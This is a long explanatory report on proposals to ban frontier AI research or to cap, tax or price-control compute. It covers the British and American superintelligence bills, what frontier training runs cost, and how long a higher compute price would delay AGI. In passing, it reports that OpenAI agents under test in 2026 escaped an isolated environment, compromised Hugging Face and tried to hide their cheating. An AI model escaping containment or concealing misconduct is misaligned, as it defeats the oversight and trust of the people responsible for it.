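# Could bans on frontier AI research and controls on the price of compute stop the development of AGI?

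## What do the proposals ask for, and what would count as stopping AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at all of it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies have said publicly that they are trying to build one of these. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to stop them. Some want to outlaw the research, while others want to limit the computing power that goes into a single AI system, or make it scarcer or more expensive.

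Arguments about these measures often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a halt is technically possible, whether governments would adopt one, and whether it would be permanent. Inspectors might be able to enforce a ban that no parliament will pass. Another ban might pass easily but fail within five years because the technology has advanced.

### What goes into an AI system

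Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers (called weights or parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers make them by repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that the network scores better at some task (Aguirre 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). One complete run of this process is called a training run. Nobody writes the numbers by hand, and developers cannot tell from them what the finished model will be able to do. Using the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference.

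Both need compute, meaning computing power and the specialised AI chips that supply it, such as Nvidia's H100. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 of these a second at best, so a run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the current American bill, would keep one chip busy for more than 300 years, or 10,000 chips for about twelve days. Real runs take longer, because chips rarely work at full speed.

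Compute is only part of it, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Training it may have cost around $43,000 at the time, and training an equivalent today costs about $73, which they call a more than five-hundredfold gain in efficiency. Since the figures are in dollars, some of the gain must come from cheaper and faster chips, but better methods clearly account for much of it.

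A rough formula puts the pieces together:

effective compute = (money spent ÷ price of compute) × gains from algorithmic progress

The part in brackets is physical compute. The three policies available to governments affect different terms. A research ban prohibits work that makes general AI more capable at any scale, so it mainly affects the last term. A training cap legally limits the physical compute that may go into one model. Compute price controls (taxes, legal minimum or maximum prices, tradable permits) affect the price. For example, a tax reduces the number of operations a given budget can buy.

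Each measure leaves developers a way to keep advancing. If better methods halve the compute needed for the same result every year, a developer who trains right up to a fixed cap will have eight times the effective compute after three years, without breaking any rule. A research ban has to cover scaling up as well as new methods, or a company can run last year's method on a bigger cluster of chips. A tax on compute does not stop developers who are willing to pay it.

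How capable AI already is also matters. Leahy and Alfour report that AI systems already do most software development tasks, that mathematicians increasingly use them, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The strongest models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes in large groups. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI models being tested in summer 2026 broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company.

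Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. Aguirre requires high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence together, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Someone who requires only typical human performance across a wide range of tasks could fairly say that AGI has arrived. This ambiguity is a serious problem in a criminal statute.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

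In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs would not pause quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned the idea into legal text. Member states would prohibit civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The prohibition covers possession and use as well as development, so a country could not keep a model that already exceeded the limit. A separate clause bans AGI and superintelligence by name, regardless of how much compute was used to build them. Miotti expected algorithmic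 progress to make systems below the thresholds more capable, so the treaty provides for a review at least once a year and says that the thresholds will need to come down. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely.

The treaty's drafting is awkward. For example, one definition counts only 32-bit operations towards the cap, but developers now do most training with shorter 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading would exclude most of a modern training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, has since drafted a much more detailed agreement based on the same kind of limit.

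Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent both AGI and superintelligence from being built. His essay proposes hard caps on the compute used to train models and on the compute used to run them. The second cap, which is less common in these proposals, would limit how fast a finished model can run, because he considers a system that thinks hundreds of times faster than people dangerous for that reason alone. Some of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Developers of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would also be strictly liable for any harm it causes, even if they were not negligent. Aguirre would still allow capable "Tool AI" that does not combine all three.

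In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a narrower statement, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The statement set no compute threshold and did not mention AGI. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists signatories as politically far apart as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A ban on superintelligence is easier to endorse than a ban on AGI because supporters can still disagree about less capable systems, including AGI.

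Two bills followed in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British one on 8 September. ControlAI, the non-profit that Miotti now runs, drafted it. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it is a private member's bill of a kind that very rarely becomes law. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence.

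That sounds narrow, and Miotti insists that the campaign is "not about AI in general". The draft reaches a good deal further. Besides superintelligence itself, it covers three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources, which must include compute. The Home Secretary could require large suppliers to record who gets it, how much, and for what purpose.
- Skills, which must include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in any of these.
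- Accelerants, which must include automated AI research. Pursuing this would be a crime in itself.

If a British company trains a general model that reasons and plans better, the model will probably also be better at hacking and at making money. If any listed skill improves materially, the draft presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence. A prosecutor would still have to show that the company ignored that risk or went ahead unreasonably, but few corporate lawyers would be comfortable with the company's position. Individuals face up to life in prison. Companies face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and on conviction the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The draft doesn't use the term AGI, but it would make AGI very hard to build in Britain. It doesn't cover work done wholly outside the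 country, so it also obliges the government to seek an international ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill on 23 September, after its key definition had changed over the preceding three weeks. The summary released with the bill's announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That would have banned AGI as well, and arguably some models already on sale. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that by the day of introduction the definition covered AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions ban systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, but the later one does not ban a system merely for matching human performance.

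AGI would instead come under the bill's second part, a pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once, and that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). So for AGI the bill amounts to a temporary halt, after which the department could license it.

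The bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" complicate this reading. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on systems that show these characteristics, which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify their own functions. Stan's account of the official summary is milder, treating self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A strict ban on systems capable of deceiving people might cover models that already exist, since Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating. Casar also said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input. This part of the bill is close to the British ban on automated AI research.

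The maximum penalties are 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. Tom's Guide reported in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that the bill was still in committee. Neither bill has its government's support, and the heads of several leading labs have called for slower development instead of a ban.

None of these proposals puts a price on compute. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions that Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 for a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. That tax would not change what the companies pay for each additional computation, though.

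### Ban the product or restrict the inputs?

Sanders's earlier Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (March 2026), would stop construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. This would limit the supply of compute and presumably raise its price.

ControlAI wants life sentences for building superintelligence, but it opposes a data centre ban. Leahy and Alfour, writing for the group, argue that such a ban would not work. Companies would spend the money on better algorithms, run stronger models in existing data centres, or build in the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese companies would carry on. They also argue that compute and today's AI systems are useful for defence, science and the economy, so a country that gives them up alone is disarming itself. They would restrict inputs only through agreements that take effect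 once enough countries have joined. But they would accept a single country banning superintelligence, because they think nobody could control such a system and a country loses nothing by forgoing it.

The first reason also counts against a British ban on superintelligence, because companies can move abroad to escape it just as they can to escape an American ban on data centres, and neither ban covers foreign developers. The second reason is better, but it depends on banning superintelligence without restricting its useful precursors, which ControlAI's own British draft does not do.

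The argument for restricting inputs is mostly practical. Nobody can tell in advance whether a model will be superintelligent, because developers learn what it can do by testing it after training. By then it may be too late to apply the law. Chips and power stations, however, are visible before training starts. Miotti's treaty used compute as a stand-in for capability for this reason, and Aguirre adds that only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware, so there are few places to check.

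ControlAI accepts much of this. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and that satellites can spot large data centres. These facts would make a ban on superintelligence enforceable. Miotti also warns that within a few years, building superintelligence could take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. The remaining disagreement is over whether to limit compute or only monitor it, and whether any country should go first.

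### Four possible outcomes

The natural baseline for judging any of these measures is the date when somebody would have built AGI without it. Nobody knows that date, and nobody could observe it after a ban, so every estimate of a delay is partly a guess. Still, four outcomes are different enough to distinguish.

1. A permanent stop. Nobody builds AGI, and the rules hold indefinitely. They have to keep up with every improvement in chips and methods, and bind every state or group that could make the attempt.
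2. A delay of decades. AGI arrives at least ten years later than it otherwise would have.
3. A delay of months or years. Anything shorter than ten years belongs here, including a pause that works exactly as intended and then ends.
4. A mere change in who builds AGI first. The date hardly moves, but the builder is a different company, a rival country or a secret government project.

A two-year delay might also change who develops AGI first, but it still counts as a delay. The fourth outcome covers cases where the measures barely delay AGI.

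The proposals do not all aim at the first outcome. The 2023 letter asked for the third. Miotti's treaty and the 2025 statement would both allow development to resume once people knew how to do it safely, so their supporters could regard a delay of decades as a complete success if researchers used the time well. Aguirre also leaves open building more powerful systems eventually.

A ban on superintelligence could also succeed while somebody builds AGI. The American bill would allow this with a charter from the new department. If the best models of late 2026 already qualify as AGI, it is too late to prevent AGI, and a ban could only prevent superintelligence.

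## What does it cost to train a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and estimates of what one costs run from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions. The estimates differ so much mainly because people count different things:

- The final training run, which produces the model that the company releases.
- All research compute, which also includes experiments, test runs and models that never come out.
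- The data centre that houses the chips.
- The staff.

Adding these up would count some money twice, because a company that rents chips already pays for the data centre through its rent. The distinction also matters for policy, because a tax on compute would raise the cost of every experiment, not only the final run.

### The final training run

The cost of a run depends on how many operations it takes, how fast the chips work, and what an hour of chip time costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

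cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. It is always well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, has a peak speed of about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, one chip performs 8.1 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 123,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in about five days. At $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost just under half a million dollars.

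But $4 is now a low price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied B200 rental price of $9.52 an hour for late November. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that B200 rents had risen 120% since January, according to the price index Ornn. Together these figures suggest that the price was a little over $4 at the start of 2026. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports smaller increases on the Silicon Data index, where B200 prices rose 28% on the spot market between May and November but only 14% for two-year contracts. So $9.52 is probably closer to what a newcomer pays for chips at short notice than to what a big lab pays under a long contract.

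The 50% utilisation is optimistic too, and halving it would double the cost. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They assume only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model learns by trial and error, because the chips spend much of that phase running the model to generate answers.

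| Size of run | B200 chip-hours at 50% utilisation | Cost at $4 an hour | Cost at $9.52 an hour | Cost at $9.52 an hour and 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the cap in Miotti's treaty) | 123,000 | $0.5 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (the threshold in the American bill) | 1.2 million | $4.9 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 million | $49 million | $118 million | $235 million |
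| 10^27 FLOP | 123 million | $494 million | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |

The table probably understates the gap in cost between small and large runs. To finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about seven weeks, a developer needs 100,000 B200s at 50% utilisation on a very fast network, while a hundred chips could do 10^24 FLOP in the same time. Elon Musk said in December that rents were rising for large, well-networked blocks of chips and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 where network speed matters little, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Musk has a financial interest because his company rents out chips on a huge scale, but the pattern is plausible.

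The largest training run known by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, from Musk's AI company, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Renting B200s for a run of that size would cost roughly $600 million at the November price and 50% utilisation, or $1.2 billion at 25%.

Two years earlier, the widely cited *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had forecast costs of this order, with the largest runs exceeding a billion dollars by 2027. It estimated what 45 frontier models had cost in electricity and wear on the hardware, and found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1.

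The costliest publicly known training run hasn't quite reached a billion dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, when it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices. The record had grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, roughly doubling each year, which is at the slow end of the range in the 2024 study. But labs often keep the size of their runs secret, so one may already have spent more than a billion dollars on a run. Estimates also depend on the accounting method. Cottier and colleagues' estimates were about twice as high on average when they used cloud rental prices instead of the wear on hardware. On the available evidence, the forecast looks slightly early, though it was right that costs would rise.

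Labs also stopped putting every budget increase into a bigger final training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### All research compute

Before a company commits tens of thousands of chips to a training run for weeks, its researchers test new methods on small models, check whether the gains persist on larger ones, and generate artificial training data. Some of the models they train never become products. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who considers such experiments essential before a long and expensive run.

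These experiments cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of the models it released. One company in one year is weak evidence, so Denain and Wu looked for others. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on research compute. For each model the two companies had released, Denain and Wu took or estimated the FLOP of the final run and converted it into dollars with the formula above, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later, because developers pay for compute before they release the model. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and utilisation rates to see how much the result changed.

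| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The exact shares of spending that went to final runs are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's figure covers only rented compute, not any hardware it owns. Still, under any reasonable assumptions, final runs would remain a minority of the spending at all three companies.

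These figures are shares of spending, while caps limit the number of operations. Chips sit idle more during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers are fixing bugs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, a lab could continue much of its research under a training cap, as long as each experiment stayed below the limit.

The sums have grown enormously since 2024. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. This includes the cost of serving customers, and Anthropic doesn't publish the split between training, research and serving. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the documents for the company's planned share listing that, of the $8.95 billion spent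 on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. OpenAI has committed to spend even more, about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic paid extra for some of its compute because it needed chips quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, which attributes the quarter's loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, and to $2.0 billion in charges for a donation scheme. Two labs doing the same amount of computing can therefore have very different bills, depending on how far ahead they ordered.

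### The data centre and the staff

Epoch AI estimated on its finance page in May 2026 that a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate is close to the $35 billion capital cost that Epoch AI gives for the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, which has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

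Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. They wear out or become obsolete long before the building does, so the yearly cost depends heavily on how long they last. Epoch AI's model gives a total of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the whole site. This rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Under the model's assumptions about price and usage, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, only around 7% of the total.

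These figures give a rough cost per chip-hour for an owner of the chips. In the model, each rack holds 72 chips from the same generation as the B200 and draws around 130 kilowatts, so a megawatt runs about 550 chips. An hour of one chip then costs its owner a little under $2 if the chips stay on all year, which is less than a fifth of the November rental price. A company with its own data centre could do a run of 10^27 FLOP at 50% utilisation for a little over $200 million, while a newcomer renting at short notice would pay more than $1 billion.

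Few developers pay the $38 billion themselves. They sign long contracts with companies that build and own the sites, which helps those companies borrow. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals in the original filing would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop compute from growing in the near term. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped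 in the third quarter*.

Anthropic spent almost six times as much on compute as on staff in its latest quarter. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that the company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 people. That is over $322,000 each for three months, though nearly two-thirds of it was in shares.

Staff used to account for a larger share of the cost. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues found that research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost, hardware 47–67% and energy the rest. The comparison with Anthropic is loose, because its payroll includes salespeople and its compute bill includes the cost of serving customers. But Epoch AI's breakdown of the smaller Chinese companies also shows a smaller share going to staff. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the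 first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year.

### Why a follower pays less

The leader spends most of its research budget finding out which data, architecture and training methods work at scale. A follower who already knows this can skip much of that research. If the final run accounts for a tenth of the leader's spending on research compute, a follower who knew the whole recipe could in principle reproduce the result for a tenth of that spending, even with the same chips and methods. Waiting also lowers the cost, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

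Denain and Wu list several ways a developer's findings reach its competitors. Researchers publish some of them, and others spread as rumours. A competitor can study a finished model's behaviour to work out how the developer made it. Knowing that something is possible also saves a lot of money on dead ends. A follower can also train its own model on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose.

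Distillation, which means training a model on another model's responses, may now be a sizeable business. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other labs that distill its models. That is about $2 billion of its $33 billion in revenue over nine months. Nobody outside the company knows how much of it came from rival labs.

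If followers save money by skipping the experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute than of the leader's. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is barely above OpenAI's figure. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. The absolute sums are more informative. MiniMax and Z.ai each built a range of competitive models for 3–4% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, although they started later and their models were behind the frontier.

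Money and chips don't guarantee a good model without good methods. Transformer notes that Grok 4's developers pre-trained it on more data than any previous model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked improved methods that other labs had found.

The discount also lasts only as long as there is somebody to follow. If a ban stopped the leading labs, a secret project or a foreign competitor could still catch up cheaply with existing models. To go further, it would have to pay for its own experiments, and progress would become much more expensive. This is an argument for stopping early, and it is strongest if the leaders' unpublished methods do not leak.

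### Who can afford a run

Very few organisations can pay for the whole process at the frontier. By Epoch AI's count, five labs had frontier-level compute at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres alone hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which could do 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks if they all worked on one task at 50% utilisation. A rich state could pay for a gigawatt data centre, provided that it could buy the chips, but a mid-sized technology company or a university could not.

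Those same 1.7 million chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the most that Miotti's treaty would allow, in about twenty minutes. A run just over that limit costs one or two million dollars at current rents, well within the budget of a large research grant or a newly funded start-up. A developer can rent a few hundred chips instead of building a data centre, and doesn't need to be a leading lab to find them, since Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Thousands of companies, universities and government agencies could afford such a run, although fewer of them have people who could carry it out well.

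Training a model with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the American bill would pause development, costs about $12–24 million, which a great many companies could still afford. The number of companies becomes small only at around 10^26 FLOP, and it is growing there too. Grok 3, the first known model above 10^26 FLOP, came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of organisations is smaller, because several of these models will come from the same developers.

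A government that wants to stop only the largest runs therefore has to regulate a handful of wealthy companies, most of which it already knows. If it sets the limit at 10^24 because it fears what better methods will achieve with small runs, it has to monitor thousands of organisations that could break the rule for the price of a house in San Francisco.

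## Could taxes or price controls on compute hold back AGI?

A charge that doubled the price of compute worldwide would probably delay AGI by a few months. A delay of years would require a charge that multiplied every year, and a government would do better to limit compute directly long before the charge grew so large. The length of the delay depends on how fast AI is improving and how much extra developers will pay for compute. The chip shortage of 2026 gives some evidence of how much they will pay.

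### Five ways to act on the price

A government that wants to change the price of compute has at least five options:

- Tax the stock of compute, meaning chips or data centres. The owner pays whatever the chips are doing.
- Tax the flow, meaning the use of compute. The charge could fall on each operation, or on each token, the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes.
- Set a legal minimum price. Buyers pay more, as they would under a tax, but sellers keep the extra money.
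- Set a legal maximum price. If it is below the market price, buyers want more compute than sellers offer, and somebody has to ration it.
- Issue tradable permits. The government fixes the total amount of compute, and trading between permit holders sets the price.

A minimum price would be an odd way to stop AGI, because the extra money would go to Nvidia and the cloud companies, which could spend it on more capacity. Google and Musk's SpaceX both rent out chips and build frontier models, so the rule would help fund that work. A minimum rental price would also not affect any lab that owns its chips.

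A maximum price would change who gets the existing chips without reducing their number, but over several years it would make manufacturers less willing to build factories. Some rationing already happens without a legal maximum. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes how TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Long contracts commit much of the remaining capacity, so some buyers cannot get more at any price. Under a legal maximum, the biggest labs would probably still be among the first to get chips.

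Permits limit quantity rather than price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies the idea to AI, starting from the corporate race to buy chips. But a limit on total compute doesn't limit any single training run. If frontier labs outbid everyone else for the permits, the largest runs could keep growing while universities and small companies lose their compute.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to set a legal minimum or maximum price for compute to stop AGI. Taxes have far more supporters, but few of them have AGI in mind.

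### What the tax proposals are for

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation, among others. The aims he gives are to raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, charge data centres for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit the companies' power; they do not include preventing AGI.

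The proposals in Congress have similar aims. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressive plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom, ranging from token taxes to an excise tax on data centres' energy use. Senator Elizabeth Warren backs the energy tax. Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, reports that she wants to offset rising household electricity bills and quotes her saying "the bigger the data center, the more they pay".

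Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September, would create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes it as a response to job losses. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* notes that other supporters of a compute tax want it to pay for a universal basic income.

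In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on model use at the point of sale to soften the economic effects of AGI, which they assume could shrink the tax base and lower living standards. The surcharge would raise the most money in a world where AGI exists and everybody uses it.

Some people want a tax to slow AI down. According to Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". But automation is much broader than AGI, and a government could slow automation without stopping AGI.

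The closest thing to a tax designed against dangerous AI is a proposal in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, which the blogger Zvi wrote when GPT-4 was new. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who had suggested a small tax on each call to a language model to discourage people from leaving models running in a loop unsupervised. Zvi objected that this would push users towards fewer, longer calls and towards the most powerful models, whose answers would be worth the tax. It would also leave training untaxed. He would rather tax training runs, at a rate that rises more than proportionally with their size, or tax chips when they are made or sold, which would also help the government track them. His proposal is incomplete, since he doesn't suggest a rate.

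### How much time would a higher price buy?

Suppose that developers spend exactly what they would have spent anyway, but compute costs p times as much. They can then buy only 1/p as much of it. If effective compute would otherwise grow by a factor of g each year, they make up the lost ground after t years, where g^t = p. So:

delay in years = ln p ÷ ln g

The hard part is choosing g. Epoch AI thought frontier labs could keep multiplying the compute in their training runs by five each year for another year or two. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result each year, g is 10. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total stock of compute was growing more slowly, by a factor of about 2.2 a year. With the same improvement in methods, g would then be 4.4. If physical compute stopped growing and only methods improved, g would be 2.

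| Rise in the price of compute | Delay if g = 2 | Delay if g = 4.4 | Delay if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1 month |
| Twofold | 1 year | 5.6 months | 3.6 months |
| Tenfold | 3.3 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| Hundredfold | 6.6 years | 3.1 years | 2 years |

Commenters on an online forum reached a similar conclusion with less calculation. One judged that a worldwide 100% surtax on AI chips would delay AGI by only months, since effective compute was more than doubling each year. Another asked for the source of that growth rate and hoped that slowing hardware and methods together might multiply the effect, but conceded that a one-off tax delays growth in compute without lowering its rate. A fair reply was that a few months could still be useful and that a tax designed for delay could be much higher.

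The formula assumes fixed budgets, but developers may respond by spending more. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If the amount of compute that developers buy is proportional to 1/p^ε, the delay becomes ε × ln p ÷ ln g. Fixed budgets correspond to ε = 1. With g = 10, doubling the price has these effects:

- At ε = 0, developers double their spending, buy as much compute as before and lose no time.
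- At ε = 0.5, they spend 41% more, buy 29% less compute and lose under two months.
- At ε = 2, they halve their spending, buy a quarter of the compute and lose about seven months.

The big labs are probably near the low end of the range for moderate price rises. At its third-quarter level of use, Anthropic's reserve of $146.6 billion could cover the extra cost for more than three years if the price doubled, but for less than two quarters if it rose tenfold. So a small charge might cause almost no delay, while a huge one might exhaust the labs' money and cause more delay than the formula predicts.

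The tax rate is also different from p. Next year's supply of chips is nearly fixed because factories take years to build. If all the available chips would sell at $40,000 each without a tax, a 50% tax would force the seller to cut its own price to about $27,000 to sell them all, and buyers would still pay $40,000. As long as the seller still makes a profit at the lower price, the tax comes out of that profit, and developers get just as many chips. Such a tax might be a very good way to raise money, but it wouldn't delay AGI.

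Over a longer period, a tax could do more than the formula suggests. Epoch AI puts the lead time for a new cutting-edge chip factory at four to five years. If manufacturers believed a heavy tax was coming, they might not build new factories. This is probably the best argument for raising the price of compute, though it holds only if investors expect the tax to survive several elections.

To freeze effective compute, the price would have to rise by a factor of g every year. With g = 10 and fixed budgets, an operation would have to cost ten times its untaxed price after one year and a thousand times after three. A training run that would have cost $1 billion would cost $1 trillion after three years. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.5 instead, the price would have to rise a hundredfold each year.

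These figures assume that budgets would otherwise keep growing. They would stop growing at some point, but the charge would have to keep rising even then. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that chip prices per FLOP fall by about 30% a year. If better training methods also halve the compute needed each year, the ratio of the taxed price to the untaxed price would have to nearly triple every year, reaching about 23 after three years. No legislature is likely to vote for that schedule, and a charge that rose automatically would require an official estimate of how fast secret training methods are improving.

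### The 2026 chip shortage as a test

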